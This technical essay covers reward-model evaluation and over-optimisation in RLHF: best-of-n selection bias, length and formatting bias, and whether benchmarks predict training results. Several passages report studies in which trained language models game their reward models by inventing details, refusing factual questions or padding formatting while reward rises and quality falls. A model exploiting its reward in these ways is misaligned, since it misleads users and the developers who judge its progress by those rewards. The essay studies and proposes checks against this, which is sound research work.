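Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested this on real outputs in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, comparing rankings based on global scores with Bradley–Terry rankings. Their global scores are averages of separate grades, such as the number of edits needed to turn each output into the correct text. When they added long random strings to 5% of a text generator's outputs, its edit-based score fell to near the bottom, while the Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed.

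A third kind of grade, based on overlapping characters, hardly changed either. It has a fixed minimum, so extra junk can lower it only so far. The important difference is therefore whether a terrible output can count for more than an ordinary failure, and in pairwise comparisons it can't. That may be acceptable for poems, but for medical advice a rare dangerous answer could matter more than many slightly better ones.

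Comparisons can also reward overconfidence. In a test on detecting toxic comments, the output closer to the correct label won. Some classifiers output only 0 or 1, so whenever they were right, they beat a rival that was right with 90% confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and the Bradley–Terry scores was −0.23. Levtsov and Ustalov used only three datasets, all with fairly old models, but the mechanism is general because a comparison records only which output won, not by how much.

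### The best of sixteen

A reward model scores individual responses, which avoids averaging over prompts. But using it to pick the best of several samples brings back the selection bias seen with the 27 leaderboard variants, because the highest-scoring response is usually both good and overrated.

Suppose that true quality and the error in the score are independent, and that both follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. Then the expected quality of a response, measured from the average, is

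$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} \times \text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{score}$$

| Samples | Score of the best-scored response | Its true quality | Quality with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With 16 samples, the chosen response appears to be 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average but is really only 1.25 above.

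Selection still helps in this example, and more samples keep improving the result. Independent normal errors make the chosen response's score too high, but they don't make the response itself worse. It gets worse only if the errors favour particular kinds of bad response.

### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are the best-known features that can attract votes without improving the content. Style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced on Chatbot Arena, estimates their effect by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the model is

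$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}\right)$$

Dividing the length difference by the total length makes 40 tokens against 20 a big difference and 520 against 500 a small one. If $\gamma$ were 1, an answer twice as long as the other would gain 0.33 logits, or 58 Elo points, which the fit would attribute to length instead of to the model.

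The first version of the adjustment covered length, headers, bold text and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Adjusting a score for style can also remove real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be longer because it explains each step. The adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style, but users receive the answers as the models wrote them.

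The fit also adjusts only for the features on its list. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the list after newer models had become more expressive, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. A better test would have people compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in style. Li and colleagues say they want to run randomised trials of this kind.

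A reward model is easy to test this way, because a computer can remove the formatting from thousands of responses and score them again. The test can reveal features that the reward model overrates, which matter most when training makes them more common.

### Beyond the compared responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has this feature, at full strength, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest reward.

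In pairs of different responses drawn from the starting model, this reward picks the better one 92% of the time, because the third response is so rare. But KL-regularised training makes it common when $\beta$ is small:

| Strength of training | Share of the third response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
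| $\beta$ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As a language model is optimised against a reward model, the reward keeps rising, while quality rises and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern, known as over-optimisation, in a 2023 paper. They trained language models on one reward model and used a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the pattern appeared in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the problem gets worse during training because the reward model has to extrapolate to new kinds of text as the language model's responses change.

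The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) mentions steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possibilities. The shape depends on whether the errors favour the responses that training makes more common.

### What recent experiments found

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, each separately with a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The researchers used the average of two stronger reward models to measure true quality.

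In every combination, the reward kept rising while true quality levelled off. The table's third column shows how much of the total reward gain had no matching gain in quality. The next two columns show how much of this unmatched gain the researchers linked to length and to formatting. These two estimates overlap. The researchers also asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

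| Language model | Reward model | Gain without matching quality | Linked to length | Linked to formatting | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 22% | 35% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 14% | 8% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 30% | at most 4% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 22% | at most 4% | 30% | 98% |

The two reward models had the same accuracy, but training with them produced opposite bad habits. Neither checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher rewards for confident detail, and the language models trained with it almost always invented details, a modest increase from 83–95% of the time before training. The Llama reward model gave higher rewards for signs of diligence, and the language models trained with it mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer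 instead.

Early in training, most of the gain in score reflected better quality. In one run with Qwen as both models, the share of the gain not matched by better quality rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Choosing the best of 256 responses from the untrained models didn't exploit formatting at all, because selection can only use what the starting model already writes.

Wang and colleagues think the KL penalty kept quality from falling, and quality did fall slightly in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. But the measure of quality also consisted of reward models. An AI judge from another family agreed with it on about 86% of pairs, so the measure may have errors too.

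Quality did fall in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models with a cheap AI judge that checked responses against written criteria instead of comparing them. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded the responses to a separate set of prompts. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

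A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between two judges' scores, but not one score falling while the other rises. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, this raised the largest model's average late in training from 50.4% to about 57%.

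Another remedy is to retrain the reward model with new comparisons of the language model's current responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Do benchmarks predict training results?

Benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which the better response gets the highest reward. This measure is useful for best-of-n selection. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and their benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models favour style over substance, also found that higher scores went with larger best-of-n gains in code and maths.

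For training, accuracy is a much weaker guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *RewardBench 2* trained the same language model with 17 reward models, and those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar results. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different starting model than the language model in training. The paper concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

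*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI judges that scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. A language model trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse, although its reward kept rising. When the second judge picked the right response, its stated reasons didn't match the reference reasons 37% of the time, compared with 20% for the first. For example, a judge might choose a kind answer because it has bullet points, and training on that judge's verdicts would produce more bullet points. The reasons may not explain the whole difference, since there were only two judges and the first was closely related to the model it trained. But training judges to give sound reasons also improved the language models trained with them, which supports the idea that the reasons matter.

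Even perfect accuracy isn't enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can rank three responses perfectly, but they give training almost no reason to prefer one to another. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

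$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is across the starting model's own responses to a prompt. Cutting it to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The same reward model can therefore work well for one language model and badly for another that rarely writes the responses it separates clearly.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each of six reward models, after putting the rewards on a common scale. After one pass through the data, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on standard pairs. The average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. One of the six reward models had perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance, which makes accuracy look like a worse predictor than it would in an ordinary sample. High variance also doesn't make up for poor accuracy.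 In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward hardly matters if the language model almost never writes that response, or if the reward is still below the model's average. Underrating a mediocre response can even help if the response is common at the start of training, because rewarding it can keep the model writing it for a long time before it finds a better one.

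Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes among responses with below-average rewards. They trained four language models with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

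### Checks for each use

When a reward model picks the best of several samples, the reward it gives the winner is too high on average. A second judge with unrelated errors can compare winners with random samples from the same batches. If the judge doesn't clearly rate the winners higher, the selection isn't helping. Even if it does, each winner still needs an absolute check, because it may only be the best of a bad batch.

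Filtering data with a score threshold requires checking responses just above and below it, separately for each kind of prompt because of the per-prompt offsets. When quality and error have equal variances, as in the earlier example, only 47% of the responses scored in the top tenth are truly in the top tenth by quality. A threshold can improve the average quality of a dataset, but it can't guarantee that a particular response is correct.

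For training, developers should measure the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its rewards on the language model's own responses to the training prompts, and repeat this as those responses change. An outside judge should also compare current responses with earlier ones, because a rising reward doesn't show that the responses are improving. Developers can then keep the version that judge rates best, which may not be the last one. But testing every 20 steps over 600 steps gives 30 versions, and picking the best of them creates the same selection error as picking the best of 30 responses. The final test therefore needs new prompts and, ideally, a different judge.

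To choose between two language models, a developer can compare them on prompts from the intended use. With 200 prompts, the margin of error for a 64% win rate is about 7 percentage points. This may be enough to choose the better model overall, but not to find rare, serious failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, there is a 13% chance that none will appear among the 200, and each one that does appear will count as only one loss. The developer needs to count such failures separately and use prompts designed to provoke them.
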